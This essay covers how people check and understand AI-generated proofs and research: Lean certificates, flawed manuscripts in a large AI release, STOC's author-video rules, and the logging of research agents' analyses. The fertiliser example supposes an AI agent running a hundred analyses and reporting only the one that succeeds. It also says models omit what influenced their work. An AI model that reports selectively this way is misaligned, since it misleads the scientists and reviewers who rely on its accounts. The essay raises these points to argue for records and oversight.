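When Aaronson wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he hadn't yet understood the proof, but he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone through it and understood it. Four of those experts, Blanc, Docter and colleagues, had already explained it for others in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (2026). They divide the argument into four main steps and connect each with earlier work. They also prove a numerically weaker result than the original because this makes the main ideas easier to see, which helps a student but not a checking program.

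People also needed experts to tell them what the result meant. A computer scientist with 137,000 followers on X wrote that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out one type of quantum speedup, which he and Ambainis had never expected to exist, and does not affect the famous ones, such as the fast method for factoring large numbers.

Understanding a proof can also show how original it is. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had expected any proof to need new concepts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that number theorists who worked through this one were surprised to find only known ideas, combined in a way that nobody had noticed.

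### Steps that a reader can check

That proof was part of a release of 722 manuscripts, far more than mathematicians could read closely in a few weeks. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, a small slip such as writing x − 5 where the calculation gives x + 5. Every later line may follow correctly from the mistake, so readers need to see the line where it happened to find it or to check whether the argument still holds once it is corrected.

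None of the three came with Lean code, and a formal proof could not have contained the slip. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code, but according to Xena, the code for around 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. A reader who is told that a paper has been "checked in Lean" should therefore ask which of its statements were checked.

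Not all specialists in formal proof want to formalize everything quickly. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but expect a careless one to do lasting damage. As the group-theory example shows, this could happen if later proofs come to depend on thousands of definitions that no person has read.

### Asking authors to explain their own papers

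STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has responded by requiring a 20-to-30-minute video with every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting. The video tests the authors, at least one of whom must explain the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a human author to give the talk and appear on screen.

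The committee gives its reasons in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cares about it. The committee expected a flood of such papers, a larger share of mediocre ones, and talks at which authors couldn't answer basic questions. It also limited each author to five papers, put authors' names on submissions and made the papers public. Even so, STOC listed 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years and slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 the committee thought reasonable to expect.

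STOC requires a video even for a paper with a perfect formal proof, because the committee's main concern is that somebody can answer for the work. The argument for explanation starts from the same concern. STOC also requires all listed authors to be human and makes them responsible for the submission.

The video is a fairly weak test of understanding, because an author could rehearse a script that an AI wrote, and reviewers can't question a recording. Reviewers don't have to watch it, although they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. A ten-minute conversation would reveal more. For example, a reviewer could remove one assumption and ask the author which step fails. But the committee would have to hold well over a thousand of these conversations. The committee calls the rules experiments and intends to change them based on what it learns.

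### Recording what a research agent tried

Failed attempts don't weaken a proof. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be equally valid whether Claude found it on the first attempt or after ten thousand failures. In the empirical sciences, however, failed attempts can change how strong the evidence for a result is.

Suppose an AI agent has data on a fertiliser that does nothing. It can compare yields by crop, by region or by year, leave out unusual farms, or adjust for rainfall. By the usual standard, each analysis has a 5% chance of showing an effect that isn't there. If the agent tries n analyses, and their results are unrelated, the chance that at least one shows an effect is

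1 − 0.95ⁿ

If there is no real effect and each independent analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% for 20 analyses and over 99% for 100. An agent can run 100 analyses in an afternoon. It could then report only a successful one, with a good scientific reason for every choice in it. A reviewer could check each step, find nothing wrong, and accept a false result. Human researchers do this too, but they run fewer analyses before they tire.

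Besides a justification of the final analysis, the scientist needs a record of what the agent set out to test before it saw the data, every analysis it ran, and any data it left out. The agent's software should save this record automatically while the agent works, because models often leave out things that influenced their work when asked about it later.

An agent can also flag that its results need an outside check. Anthropic reports that Claude, after obtaining a new result related to the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, offered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. Claude thus specified the expertise it needed, which many requests for help leave out. Two Anthropic mathematicians then studied how the result related to earlier work.

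### Believing that one understands

Good records help only those scientists who realise they need to consult them. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They describe three illusions. Scientists may mistake a model's accurate predictions for an understanding of why things happen. They may believe that their field is exploring every hypothesis when it is exploring only those that suit AI tools. They may also treat an AI's output as free of any point of view, although it reflects the data and choices of the people who built it.

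An AI that predicts which proteins will bind to each other could produce the first illusion. A biologist who uses it every day may think they know why the proteins bind until a student asks and they can't explain it. Explanations don't necessarily prevent this, since people who read longer explanations from a language model became more confident but no better at judging its answers. Messeri and Crockett support their warning well with earlier psychological research and evidence of how scientists write about AI, but they didn't measure how often the illusions occur in laboratories.

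In *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) observed and interviewed life scientists and the developers who built AI software for them. Simkute concludes that scientists first need training, support while a system is new to them, and continuing contact with its developers, and that explanations should build on these. Simkute's review of other research also found a gap forming between newer experts, who know more about AI than about their subject, and older ones, for whom the reverse is true. The same explanation is unlikely to suit both groups. The fieldwork was a single case study and predates today's research agents. These agents can answer a scientist's questions about the software, but they can't replace a developer who learns from the scientist what the software gets wrong.

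### When the expert and the AI disagree

Scientists sometimes have to choose between their own answer and a model's. Suppose an expert physicist gives an AI model a long calculation that she has already done, and the model gets a different answer. She may mark the model's answer wrong, but the error could be in her own solution.

A record of accuracy can't settle such a disagreement. In this invented case, the model is right 98% of the time and the expert 95%, their errors are independent, and when both are wrong they give different answers. They disagree on about 7% of problems. In those cases, the model is right 71% of the time, the expert 28%, and neither 1%, so someone who always sided with the model would be wrong in more than a quarter of the disputes.

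A physicist who has the working for both calculations can find the first line where they differ and check which is correct. The difference might be a factor of two or a term missing from one of them. The model's steps don't have to describe how it actually found the answer, because the physicist is checking the calculation and not the model. But the steps do have to lead to the answer, and a model's written working doesn't always do that.
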